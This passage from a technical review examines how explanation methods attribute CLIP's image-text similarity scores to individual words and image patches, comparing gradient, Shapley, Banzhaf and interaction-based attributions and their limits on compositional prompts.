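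To test the scores, *Grad-ECLIP* removed words from COCO captions one at a time, most important first, and measured retrieval accuracy over five steps. It also added words in the same order. If the scores are good, accuracy should again be low for deletion and high for insertion. In the table, gradient-weighted attention is the method Paiss and colleagues used. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers without gradients.

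| Word ranking | Deletion, finding images | Deletion, finding captions | Insertion, finding images | Insertion, finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.129 | 0.254 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.108 | 0.208 | 0.115 | 0.230 |
| Attention rollout | 0.122 | 0.239 | 0.105 | 0.207 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.284 | 0.492 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

Last-layer attention did by far the worst. Removing the words with the most attention left retrieval accuracy fairly high, and adding them first gave almost no useful information. This is direct evidence that the text encoder's attention weights are a poor measure of how much words matter.

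*Grad-ECLIP*'s lead over gradient-weighted attention is small and depends on the number of layers. It adds up the scores from the last eight text layers, which worked best on the same COCO data. With only the last layer, the deletion results were 0.112 and 0.209, slightly worse than gradient-weighted attention. Using all twelve layers gave similar deletion results. The improvement from one layer to eight also shows that the last layer's scores leave out much of what the words contribute.

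### Finding the words that contradict an image

In the invented example, the most informative result for the brown dog was the negative effect of "black". Paiss and colleagues' method and *Grad-ECLIP* both discard negative terms, so neither can report it. Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, kept these terms and used them to find words that don't fit the image. Their score for token $i$ is

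$$r_i=\frac{1}{3H}\sum_{l=L-2}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,h)}_{m,i}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{m,i}}$$

where $m$ is the position of [EOS] and $L$ the number of layers. This is the average of the products for the last three layers. Nam and colleagues do not multiply the layers together because two negative values would give a positive one. They average the scores of a word's tokens and flag the word if the result is below a threshold just under zero, usually −0.00005.

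One of their tests used FOIL, a set of COCO captions, half of which contain a wrong noun similar to the correct one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The method picks the word with the lowest score as the wrong one. It found the wrong noun in 83.6% of cases with ViT-H/14, a large OpenCLIP model, and in 73.2% with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Captions have about 11 words on average, so a random guess would be right about 9% of the time. A random guess among only the nouns would do better, because only nouns are replaced.

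On nocaps-FOIL, which covers a wider range of objects, the figures were 71.6% and 60.3%. ALOHa, a slower system that combines several models and uses reference captions, reached 45.2%. CLIP models with the same general accuracy can still differ at finding the wrong word. The supplement to *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* compares two ViT-L/14 models that both reach 75.3% on ImageNet. The one trained on LAION found the wrong word in 72.8% of cases, and OpenAI's did so in 65.3%.

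Nam and colleagues also tried deletion on nocaps-FOIL, choosing the word whose removal raised the score most. This correctly identified the wrong word in 56.6% of cases, compared with 71.6% for the gradient method, and was about ten times slower. They describe deletion as performing better, but their figures show the opposite. Deletion directly measures how removing a word affects the score, but the word whose removal raises it most is often not the wrong one. Removing a noun also leaves a gap where a correct noun should be.

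Wrong words are harder to detect in real prompts, such as those in Rich-HF, a dataset of user prompts and generated images in which people labelled the words that don't fit. With ViT-H/14 and a looser threshold of −0.00001, the method found 51.6% of these words, but only 36.5% of the words it flagged were wrong. With the usual threshold, 48.7% of the flagged words were wrong, but the method found only 23.1% of the wrong words. False alarms in another test often involved small objects or parts of the background, such as "stairs" and "sky". A negative score can therefore mean that CLIP failed to recognise something that is in the picture.

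The method can also miss mismatches when the overall score is very low. According to the supplement, the gradients then spread over many words and few of them fall below the threshold, so a caption that is almost entirely wrong may have fewer flagged words than one with a single error.

### Nouns count more than other words

To compare parts of speech, Paiss and colleagues calculated word relevance for all matching image-caption pairs in the COCO validation set. They divided each word's relevance by the highest value in its caption, then averaged the results for each part of speech. Nouns had much higher relevance than any other part of speech, including adjectives and prepositions. The researchers think this is why images optimised with CLIP often don't match instructions about where objects should be.

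Deletion experiments give similar evidence. Cafagna and colleagues had CLIP choose between a COCO caption that named objects and a description of the scene, such as "the picture is shot in a baseball field". CLIP preferred the COCO caption for 95.7% of images, but only 67.2% after the researchers removed noun phrases from it. Some of that drop could be because the shortened captions contained less information overall. When the researchers compared single words to avoid this problem, CLIP preferred the word for the scene over the word for an object in 63% of cases, so nouns also differ from one another in how much they count.

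Nam and colleagues' results on Rich-HF show a similar gap for words that contradict the image. Precision is the percentage of flagged words that were wrong, and recall is the percentage of wrong words that the method flagged.

| | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Prepositions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (%) | 47.0 | 56.7 | 41.7 | 27.8 | 50.0 |
| Recall (%) | 33.7 | 20.5 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 7.6 |

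The low recall for adjectives may come partly from the method, which counts only direct contributions from the last three layers. But Paiss and colleagues' method also includes indirect contributions, and it gave adjectives low relevance too.

Concreteness may explain some of these differences. *Grad-ECLIP* compared the average scores of the 1,000 most frequent words in COCO captions with human ratings of how concrete each word is. More concrete words had higher scores, and concreteness accounted for 32% of the variation. Word frequency showed no obvious relationship with the scores, but the frequencies came from a collection of web text because CLIP's training captions are not public.

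CLIP also uses some adjectives better than others. *Grad-ECLIP* compared heatmaps for attribute words with the outlines of the matching objects in pictures of simple shapes. The average similarity was 0.67 for colours, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for locations. Adding "left" to "sphere" made no difference to how well the map fitted the object. An average for all adjectives therefore combines words CLIP can use quite well, such as "red", with words it barely uses, such as "left".

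The preference for nouns depends on training. *SuperCLIP* (2025) ranked words by their similarity to COCO images. For CLIP, the top 20 were almost all names of objects, such as "zebras" and "hydrant". For a model trained with an additional classification task, words for actions and attributes, including "brushing" and "blurry", ranked higher.

Other words still affect CLIP's scores. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested whether CLIP scored a sentence higher with a matching image than with one that didn't fit its subject, verb or object. CLIP was right in 86.87% of cases for subjects, 88.78% for objects and 81.45% for verbs. Accuracy was lowest for verbs, but still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

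### When a low score is misleading

A word can have a low contribution score because another word already provides the same information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a photo of a puppy scores 0.18 with an empty prompt, 0.27 with either "puppy" or "dog", and 0.28 with "puppy dog". Removing either word from the full prompt lowers the score by only 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.10. Gradients can have the same problem because they measure the effect of small changes around the full prompt.

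Shapley values, a concept from game theory, deal with this by averaging over prompts with different words missing:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[s(S\cup\{i\})-s(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $s(S)$ is the score with only the words in $S$. In the example, each word raises the score by 0.09 when added first and by 0.01 when added second, so each gets the average, 0.05. The two values add up to the full increase of 0.10.

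Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, applied Shapley values to CLIP's text tokens and image patches together. They replaced missing tokens with a mask token so that the remaining tokens kept their positions. Ten tokens have 1,024 possible subsets, so for an input of that size they sampled 21 at random. Shapley values can be negative, and they share credit fairly between redundant words. But they depend on many incomplete prompts, including the heavily masked ones that Baniecki and colleagues consider unreliable.

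Replacing a word instead of removing it can show whether the word is redundant or CLIP ignores it. If "dog" is redundant next to "puppy", removing it barely changes the score, but replacing it with "car" should lower the score. If CLIP ignores "dog", neither change should affect the score.

*Grad-ECLIP* ran a related test on 60 images by adding a wrong word to a correct one, as in "white horse" for a picture of a horse that isn't white. The phrase usually scored slightly lower than the correct word alone. The heatmap for "white" showed nothing, which could mean either that the word had no effect or that it lowered the score and the method discarded that negative effect.

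Small differences can still be enough for CLIP to choose the right caption. The supplement to *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* reports results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on SugarCrepe, a test in which CLIP has to choose between a correct caption and one with an error. CLIP chose correctly in 94.1% of cases when the wrong caption had a different object, 79.2% when it had a different attribute, and 65.2% when it had a different relation. CLIP therefore uses attributes, even though their relevance is much lower than that of nouns, but its use of relations is much weaker.

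CLIP's accuracy was only 62.3% when the wrong caption swapped two attributes. Combining its score with Nam and colleagues' negative word scores lowered this to 58.3%, although the same combination raised accuracy from 71.5% to 84.3% when the wrong caption had an extra attribute. If a picture shows a black cat and a white dog, every word in "a white cat and a black dog" matches something in the image. The error is in how the words are combined, which separate word scores can't represent.

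## Which word matches which part of the image

In a photo of a dog and a cat on a sofa, the contribution of "dog" to the score could come from the dog, the cat or the sofa, and a single number per word doesn't show which. The score is also a product of an image vector and a text vector, so a word's contribution always depends on the image. Moeller and colleagues therefore divide the score among pairs of one text token and one image patch. These interaction attributions located objects in captioned photos far more often than token-patch similarities did.

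### Dividing the score among pairs

Let $x$ be the numbers that represent the image and $y$ the numbers that represent the text. The encoders $g$ and $h$ turn them into the two final vectors, so the score is $s(x,y)=g(x)\cdot h(y)$. To measure what the photo and the caption contribute, one has to compare them with inputs that have no content. Moeller and colleagues use a black image, $x^0$, and a text that consists only of padding tokens, $y^0$. They start from four scores:

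$$s(x,y)-s(x^0,y)-s(x,y^0)+s(x^0,y^0)=\big[g(x)-g(x^0)\big]\cdot\big[h(y)-h(y^0)\big]$$

The left side subtracts the caption's score with a black image and the photo's score with an empty text. The last term adds back the part that both subtractions remove. The right side factors the same quantity into the change that the photo makes to the image vector, multiplied by the change that the caption makes to the text vector.

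The next step divides each change among the inputs. Suppose the text representation moves in a straight line from $y^0$ to $y$. At every point on the line, a table of slopes called the Jacobian gives the rate at which each output number changes with each input number. The average slope times the distance travelled gives the total change:

$$h_k(y)-h_k(y^0)=\sum_j J^h_{kj}\,(y_j-y^0_j),\qquad J^h_{kj}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}\big(y^0+\beta(y-y^0)\big)\,d\beta$$

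The averaging matters because the encoders are not linear. The function $z^2$, for example, grows by 9 between $z = 0$ and $z = 3$. Its slope at 3 is 6, which would predict growth of 18 over that distance, while its average slope of 3 gives the correct 9. Moeller and colleagues average over 50 points. Interaction-CAM, an earlier method that in effect uses a single point, found the right object in 54.6% of their COCO cases, far less often than the full method.

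The image side works in the same way. Multiplying the two changes gives one entry for each combination of an image number $i$ and a text number $j$:

$$A_{ij}=(x_i-x^0_i)\Big(\sum_k J^g_{ki}\,J^h_{kj}\Big)(y_j-y^0_j)$$

Apart from a small error in the averaging, the entries add up to the four-score expression. If the three scores with an empty input are close to zero, the entries also add up approximately to CLIP's score. Each patch and each token consists of hundreds of numbers, so the last step adds up the entries for each pair of patch and token. This gives 1,960 pair values for a photo with 196 patches and a caption with ten tokens.

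### From pairs to word shares

The next table shows invented values for the caption "a dog and a cat", with the patches grouped by what they show.

| | Dog patches | Cat patches | Other patches | Word's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| "cat" | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Other tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Region's share | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

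Separate explanations of the text and the image would give the totals in the last column and the last row, but these totals don't determine the values for each pair. They would stay the same if "dog" had 0.06 from the dog and 0.05 from the cat, and "cat" had 0.06 from the dog and 0.01 from the cat. CLIP would then be matching "cat" mainly with the dog.

Adding up a row gives the word's share. For token $n$, with $p$ running over the patches, it is

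$$w_n=\sum_p A_{pn}=\big[g(x)-g(x^0)\big]\cdot\Delta h_n$$

where $\Delta h_n$ is the part of the text vector's change that comes from token $n$. No step sets a weight for any token in advance. A token gets a large share if its $\Delta h_n$ is long and points in the same direction as the photo's change to the image vector, so the shares are generally unequal and differ from photo to photo.

A method can rank words well but locate them poorly in the image. Moeller and colleagues also tested InteractionLIME, which hides random words and patches and fits a weight for each word-patch pair to the resulting scores. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the words InteractionLIME ranked highest lowered the score almost as fast as removing those ranked highest by their own method (an area under the curve of 1.07 against 1.06, where lower is better). With a LAION model further trained on COCO, InteractionLIME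 did slightly better than their method (4.05 against 4.32). But with OpenAI's model, it found the object in only 34.9% of COCO cases. Moeller and colleagues suspect that its 1,000 random samples are enough for about ten text tokens but not for about 200 patches.

### Matches and mismatches

Having a value for every pair lets us check whether CLIP connects a word with the right object. Moeller and colleagues selected COCO photos with at least two kinds of object, each appearing only once. The attribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after further training on COCO.

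Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP can actively penalise mismatches. Part of the effect may come from scaling the vectors to length 1, since content that turns the image vector towards cats tends to turn it away from dogs. Either way, a word's share can shrink because of an object that another word describes. In the table, for example, "dog" would have a share of 0.15 without the cat patches.

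They also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. In a hand-made set of about 100 COCO pairs, both the score and the attribution between the changed word and the object's box fell in 95.2% of cases. On HNC (Hard Negative Captions), a dataset whose captions are built from templates, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%. So in at least 15% of the HNC cases, the score fell but the attribution did not. In those cases, the wrong word must have lowered the score through patches outside the box or by changing what the other tokens contributed.

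To find out where the matching fails, Moeller and colleagues looked at objects whose box contained less than 20% of the word's positive attribution. Each of three models had about 200 such cases. About half came from scenes in which certain objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. The rest included partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, real misidentifications and attributions that spread slightly beyond the box.

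In these scenes, the word for one object often had a positive attribution to another. Contrastive training may explain this, because a model can match "baseball bat" to the right photo by recognising the field. The attribution could then accurately describe what CLIP uses, even though the pointing game counts it as an error. The word "bat" can therefore have a large share of a photo's score even when CLIP hardly responds to the bat in the photo.

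Further training on COCO captions changed the attributions considerably, even with the ordinary contrastive loss and no bounding boxes. Pointing accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and from 63.3% to 83.2% for the LAION model. In one photo, the LAION model failed to locate the clock and had a negative attribution for the surfboard before this training, but located both afterwards. The same word in the same caption can therefore contribute differently in two models with identical architecture.

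The average proportion of positive attribution inside the box also varied by object, from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards in the LAION model before the extra training. Some of this gap is probably due to object size, because a larger box would contain more of the attribution even if it were spread evenly across the image.

### Scoring with parts of the input hidden

Baniecki and colleagues take a different approach that needs no gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of text tokens and patches, records CLIP's score each time and looks for the simple formula that best predicts these scores. In the language of game theory, the tokens and patches are players, and the score is what a group of players earns together. For a set $M$ of visible tokens and patches, the predicted score is

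$$\hat s(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Here $e_0$ is a constant, $e_i$ is the effect of one token or patch alone, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two appearing together, whether they are a token and a patch, two tokens or two patches. FIxLIP fits these numbers by minimising the average squared error over random sets in which each token or patch is visible with probability $p$. The resulting $e_{ij}$ are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which generalise an index of voting power.

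The invented "puppy dog" scores from earlier illustrate the word-word terms. With the photo fully visible, the empty prompt scores $e_0 = 0.18$, and each word alone adds 0.09. Both words together score 0.28, so their interaction is 0.28 − 0.18 − 0.09 − 0.09 = −0.08, which shows directly that the words are redundant.

FIxLIP can also turn these numbers into one share per token:

$$w_i=e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij}$$

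In the example, each word's share is 0.09 − 0.08$p$. At $p$ = 0.5 this is 0.05, the same as the Shapley value, and at $p$ = 0.7 it is 0.034. As $p$ approaches 1, the share approaches 0.01, the effect of deleting the word from the full prompt. So even for one photo and one prompt, a word has no single correct share, because the share depends on how much of the remaining input is visible. A higher $p$ gives more weight to lightly masked inputs, which Baniecki and colleagues consider more reliable.

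Their examples also show that a word can match its object and still have a negative effect on the score. In a photo of an elephant and a white bird, "white" and "bird" both interacted positively with the patch that contained the bird. But removing "bird" might have raised the score, because the word's own effect was negative. In another photo, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the written word "dollar".

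Fitting the formula takes many scores. ViT-B/16 splits a photo into 196 patches, which together with a 30-token caption make 25,425 possible pairs. For this model, FIxLIP therefore first narrows the pairs down, for example to those among the 72 most important tokens and patches. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, FIxLIP can also encode 1,000 masked photos and 1,000 masked captions in 2,000 encoder runs, then score every photo with every caption to get a million scores. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million scores per explanation.

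### How well FIxLIP predicts CLIP

The most direct way to test an explanation is to check whether it can predict CLIP's scores for new masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues drew 1,000 new masks for each of 1,000 COCO pairs and compared the predicted ranking of scores with the actual one. FIxLIP did better than all the other methods, which had rank correlations of around 0.5. It also did best when the researchers removed or inserted tokens and patches in order of importance. These tests favor FIxLIP because it learns from inputs masked in the same way. The results show that it predicts the effects of masking, but not necessarily that it explains how CLIP processes the complete input.

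Another test depends less on masking. Each image combined four ImageNet photos, and the prompt named one to four of the objects. An attribution counted as correct if it was positive between a word and the photo of the object it named, or negative between a word and any other photo. The table shows the correct proportion of all attribution for ViT-B/32, with FIxLIP at $p$ = 0.7.

| Method | One object named | Two objects | Four objects |
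|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The first two methods are at a disadvantage because they assign each patch only one value, which can't be positive for "banana" and negative for "cat" at the same time. Of the two pair methods, Moeller and colleagues' attributions did better with several objects, and FIxLIP did better with one object. So predicting masked scores more accurately did not mean matching words to objects more accurately.

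Baniecki and colleagues used the same test to compare models. With two objects, FIxLIP scored 0.81 for CLIP and 0.90 for SigLIP-2 when the models used ViT-B/32. With ViT-B/16, it scored 0.81 for CLIP, 0.82 for SigLIP and 0.88 for SigLIP-2. They conclude that word-patch interactions explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than CLIP. SigLIP-2's higher scores could also mean that it is better at telling the objects apart, because the test measures the model and the explanation together.

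The prompts also differed between models. The researchers left out every prompt with "goldfish" or "ipod" for the SigLIP models, whose tokenizer splits each of these words into several tokens. Only three of the ten four-object combinations contain neither word.

### Fewer model runs

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxySHAP, a method that estimates these interactions with less computation. ProxySHAP also starts by scoring randomly masked inputs. It then trains decision trees to predict the score from which tokens and patches are visible. One branch of a tree might apply when "dog" and a certain patch are visible and "cat" is hidden. ProxySHAP uses an exact formula to calculate the interactions from the trees, without running CLIP again. Two tokens that never occur on the same branch have an interaction of zero,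 so most pairs need no calculation.

The trees only approximate CLIP, so ProxySHAP can estimate the interactions in the remaining error and add them as a correction. The corrected result would be exact if every possible mask were evaluated, but with few samples the correction can add more noise than it removes. As a rule of thumb, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 players.

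The researchers tested ProxySHAP on 200 COCO pairs with two CLIP models, after reducing each input to about 60 to 72 tokens and patches. With the same number of model runs, between 1,000 and 100,000, it identified important parts of the input better than FIxLIP's original estimate did. The correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result, which is consistent with the rule of thumb. ProxySHAP produces the same kind of explanation with less computation, but it still relies on hiding parts of the input.

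### What the explanations depend on

Moeller and colleagues' attributions add up to CLIP's score only if the scores involving the black image or the empty text are close to zero. Suppose a photo and its caption score 0.30, the caption scores 0.17 with a black image, the photo scores 0.18 with an empty text, and the two empty inputs score 0.16 together. The attributions then add up to 0.30 − 0.17 − 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.11, little more than a third of the score. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is an approximation. Calculating the three extra scores would show how accurate it is for a given image and caption.

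Moeller and colleagues' method covers only word-patch pairs. It leaves out the separate effects of individual words and patches, as well as interactions within the text or within the image. Baniecki and colleagues think this omission explains why the method did poorly in their masking tests, which removed words and patches together. The method did well in Moeller and colleagues' own deletion tests, which removed either words or patches and kept the other input complete.

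FIxLIP similarly depends on how it hides patches and words. It replaces patches with zeros and stops the text encoder from attending to hidden words, so the remaining words keep their positions. Baniecki and colleagues list other options, such as deleting words or replacing them with a token for unknown words. They found that the score of an empty input stays about the same for captions of different lengths, but this doesn't show that the other options would give the same word shares.

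Moeller and colleagues usually calculate attributions for the hidden states of the second-to-last layer because, they explain, starting from the original inputs would take a lot of computation. They concede that these states no longer belong strictly to one word. FIxLIP avoids this problem by hiding the words themselves.

This matters especially for the end token, [EOS]. The attributions add up only if they include it, and in Quantmeyer and colleagues' experiment it already held the information about "no" by layer 8. Attributions from the second-last layer could therefore assign much of a word's influence to [EOS] and make the visible words' shares too small. If the empty text also begins with the start token, [SOS], that token's state is the same in both texts, so its share is exactly zero even though it receives most of the attention.

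Both methods also need a lot of computing resources. Baniecki and colleagues ran out of memory when they applied Moeller and colleagues' code to ViT-B/16 with captions of more than 24 tokens. FIxLIP has to compute far more scores than the simpler gradient methods, which take about a second.

### Proven limits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how changing an input affects a model's output. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the averaging technique that Moeller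 and colleagues extend to pairs, have both properties.

An input's share doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change in that input. Suppose two models each take one input, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. The input has a share of 1 in both cases because the output changed by 1 overall, but increasing the input slightly further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. A share of zero can be equally misleading, since the output may rise and fall along the way and end where it started.

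This result applies to the word shares $w_n$, because for a fixed photo they equal Integrated Gradients. The theorem concerns the worst case among sufficiently flexible models, which include ordinary neural networks. It doesn't prove that the shares mislead for CLIP, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets. It is less clear whether the result applies to FIxLIP, because its tokens are either visible or hidden, while the proof needs inputs with more than a few possible values, and because its shares need not add up to the score for most values of $p$.

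Moeller and colleagues cite the theorem and advise caution when drawing conclusions about what would happen if a word changed, but they maintain that the attributions are still useful for finding correspondences between captions and images. Their test with replaced objects doesn't answer the objection, because they calculated attributions for both captions instead of using the first caption's attributions to predict the effect of the replacement.

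*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving shares to groups instead of single features. In a caption, "hot dog" could form such a group. Moeller and colleagues add up the attributions of all tokens that name an object, but this differs from measuring the group's effect directly. In the "puppy dog" example at $p$ = 0.7, the two shares add up to 0.068, while adding both words to an empty prompt raises the score by 0.10.

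Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. To find out whether CLIP uses the colour in "a black dog", one can also score the photo against "a white dog" and "a brown dog".

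## What unequal contributions do to explanations of compositional prompts

Swapping the colours in "a black cat and a white dog" gives "a white cat and a black dog", which has the same words but describes a different photo. An explanation of CLIP's score for such a prompt should show whether CLIP connects "black" with the cat. Separate heatmaps for the words can seem to show this connection even when the score hardly depends on the colours.

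### Clear maps for a score that barely uses "black"

Suppose a photo shows a black cat and a white dog, and the correct prompt scores 0.300. The three middle columns of the table give the average cosines that a method such as TCLIP would turn into heatmaps. The last column gives how much removing the word lowers the score. All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Cat patches | Dog patches | Background | Drop in score without the word |
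|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| "cat" | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.060 |
| "white" | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| "dog" | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.055 |

The map for "black" is almost as clear as the map for "cat", yet removing "cat" lowers the score 30 times as much as removing "black". TCLIP's maps don't show this difference. The results for colour words in *Grad-ECLIP* suggest that clear maps for colours are realistic.

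With the swapped prompt and the same photo, the four maps stay roughly the same, because "black" still matches the black fur and "cat" still matches the cat. They may change a little, since the state at "cat" can include the colour before it. If the swapped prompt scores 0.299, CLIP's scale of 100 gives the correct prompt a probability of 52.5% and the wrong one 47.5%.

The maps for "black" and "cat" highlight the same animal because the black thing in the photo is a cat. They coincide just as well for the swapped prompt, which describes the cat as white, so the overlap doesn't show that CLIP links the color to the cat. Someone who sees only the maps for the correct prompt could wrongly conclude that "black" mattered about as much as "cat" or, even more easily, that CLIP had made this link.

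In the swapped prompt, "white" comes before "cat", but the map for "white" highlights the dog. A person can find this mistake by comparing the maps with the grammar of the sentence. CLIP's score involves no such comparison, so the understanding may come entirely from the person reading the maps.

Dividing the score among word-patch pairs, as Moeller and colleagues do, would show that "black" has a small share, but it would not make the score sensitive to the swap. The pair values add up approximately to the score, so if two prompts have nearly the same score, any differences between their pair values must largely cancel out.

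### Testing the score with two photos

Adding a second photo, of a white cat and a black dog, tests whether the score depends on which animal has which colour. The scores are again invented.

| Prompt | Photo A: black cat, white dog | Photo B: white cat, black dog |
|---|---|---|
| A: "a black cat and a white dog" | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| B: "a white cat and a black dog" | 0.299 | 0.312 |

CLIP scores the right prompt higher for each photo, but only by 0.001. Both prompts score higher with photo B, perhaps because its animals are easier to recognise. A search for "a black cat and a white dog" would therefore return the wrong photo.

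To isolate the effect of the colours' arrangement, one can add the two correct scores and subtract the two wrong ones. With $v_A$ and $v_B$ for the image vectors and $t_A$ and $t_B$ for the text vectors, all of length 1, this gives

$$D=v_A\cdot t_A+v_B\cdot t_B-v_A\cdot t_B-v_B\cdot t_A=(v_A-v_B)\cdot(t_A-t_B)$$

In the example, $D$ is 0.002. $D$ doesn't change if one photo or prompt scores higher overall. For $D$ to be positive, the two text vectors must differ, the two image vectors must differ, and these differences must point in similar directions.

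*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation with 300 examples, each with two captions whose colours are swapped and an image to match each caption. Image generators produced the images, and people selected those that fitted the captions. An example counts towards the text score if the model picks the right caption for each image, towards the image score if it picks the right image for each caption, and towards the group score if it does both.

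| Model | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP | 35.67 | 14.67 | 11.67 |
| SigLIP | 61.67 | 37.00 | 30.33 |
| BLIP, comparing two vectors | 75.67 | 56.00 | 51.00 |
| BLIP, processing image and text together | 94.67 | 89.00 | 87.33 |

CLIP's image score is below chance, as we would expect if both captions often score higher with the same image, as in the invented example. SigLIP did better. $D$ must be positive whenever a model passes the text test or the image test, and SigLIP passed at least one of them in 68.3% of the examples, so its $D$ was positive at least that often. A model with no information about the arrangement would have a positive $D$ about half the time. For CLIP, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 38.7%, and the true share could be higher.

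Burapacheep and colleagues ran a further experiment that pointed to word order as the main problem, rather than the generated pictures being unusual for the models. BLIP's results also show that the images contain enough information to solve the task.

### Two ways to read TCLIP's figures

Khan and Lee present a similar case for spatial relations. When they reversed a prompt, TCLIP's maps for the nouns stayed on the right objects. They call this "order invariance" and consider it a strength.

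The map for "cat" should stay on the cat when the word order changes, because the word refers to the same animal wherever it stands in the sentence. But the maps would also stay in place if CLIP ignored word order altogether. They would then look equally convincing for a false prompt, such as "a dog to the left of a cat" for a photo with the cat on the left.

The separate maps for "left" and "right" do not settle this either. "Left" might simply match the left side of the picture, and would then highlight the same area for "a cat to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the left of a cat". The bright spot for "with" between a woman and her pets could also just mark where they touch, without affecting how CLIP scores the relation.

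The two readings predict different values of $D$. Measuring it would require two photos with the animals in opposite places, and a prompt that fits each. If $D$ is close to zero on average over many such sets, the score doesn't depend on word order, however sensible the maps look. If $D$ is clearly positive, the score does depend on word order, even if the noun maps stay the same.

Khan and Lee do not report such a test, but other results suggest that CLIP makes little use of spatial words. Kang and colleagues measured 31.9% accuracy on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations in which guessing gives 25%. They tested ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Khan and Lee used. So for relations, the maps probably show where individual words match the image rather than whether CLIP has understood the sentence.

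Noun maps become more informative when a photo contains two objects of the same kind, such as a brown dog and a black dog. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding*, used 11,425 such cases in their benchmark, ARPGrounding. In this example, a gradient-based method draws one heatmap for "brown dog" and another for "black dog". A case counts as correct only if each map is brighter on average inside the right object's box than inside the other's, so guessing gives 25%.

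CLIP was right in 42.78% of the cases with different attributes. It did much worse when a relation distinguished two objects of the same kind (9.19%) and when the phrases named the same two objects in a different order (11.24%). In the latter cases, the model has to find the main object of each phrase, such as the pot in "pot behind dog", but CLIP's map highlighted the dog. If two phrases produce the same map, the case always counts as wrong, so scores far below 25% suggest that the maps often highlighted the same object for both phrases. Zeng and colleagues found that CLIP tended to prefer particular objects in a pair.

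The method failed in these cases even though it located objects well in ordinary tests. On Flickr30k, the map's brightest point was in the right place 75.26% of the time. Most photos in such tests probably have only one plausible target, so locating a phrase well is not evidence that the map takes the whole phrase into account.

A word-by-word method could pass the test with the two dogs for the wrong reason. If the map for "dog" highlights both dogs and the map for "brown" highlights the brown one, multiplying the maps leaves only the brown dog highlighted. But the multiplication connects the two words, and CLIP's own score might not depend on that connection.

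### Would equal contributions solve the problem?

Imagine a text encoder that adds up one fixed vector $c$ for each concept, with weights that depend on the position of the word:

$$t_A=a_1c_{\text{black}}+a_2c_{\text{cat}}+a_3c_{\text{white}}+a_4c_{\text{dog}}$$

$$t_B=a_1c_{\text{white}}+a_2c_{\text{cat}}+a_3c_{\text{black}}+a_4c_{\text{dog}}$$

If all the weights are equal, so that "black" counts as much as "cat", $t_A$ and $t_B$ are identical, and every image scores the same against both prompts. The embeddings are still identical if words have different weights, such as higher ones for nouns, as long as each word keeps its weight wherever it appears in the prompt.

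Unequal weights for different positions do make the vectors differ, by $(a_1-a_3)(c_{\text{black}}-c_{\text{white}})$. If the first colour counts more, prompt A is a little "blacker" than prompt B. This says nothing about which animal is black, but it can still lead to the right answer. Suppose the image encoder also adds up concepts and gives more weight to larger objects, with weights $b_{\text{cat}}$ and $b_{\text{dog}}$ for the two animals and their colours. Ignoring the scaling to length 1, the result is

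$$D=(a_1-a_3)(b_{\text{cat}}-b_{\text{dog}})\,\|c_{\text{black}}-c_{\text{white}}\|^2$$

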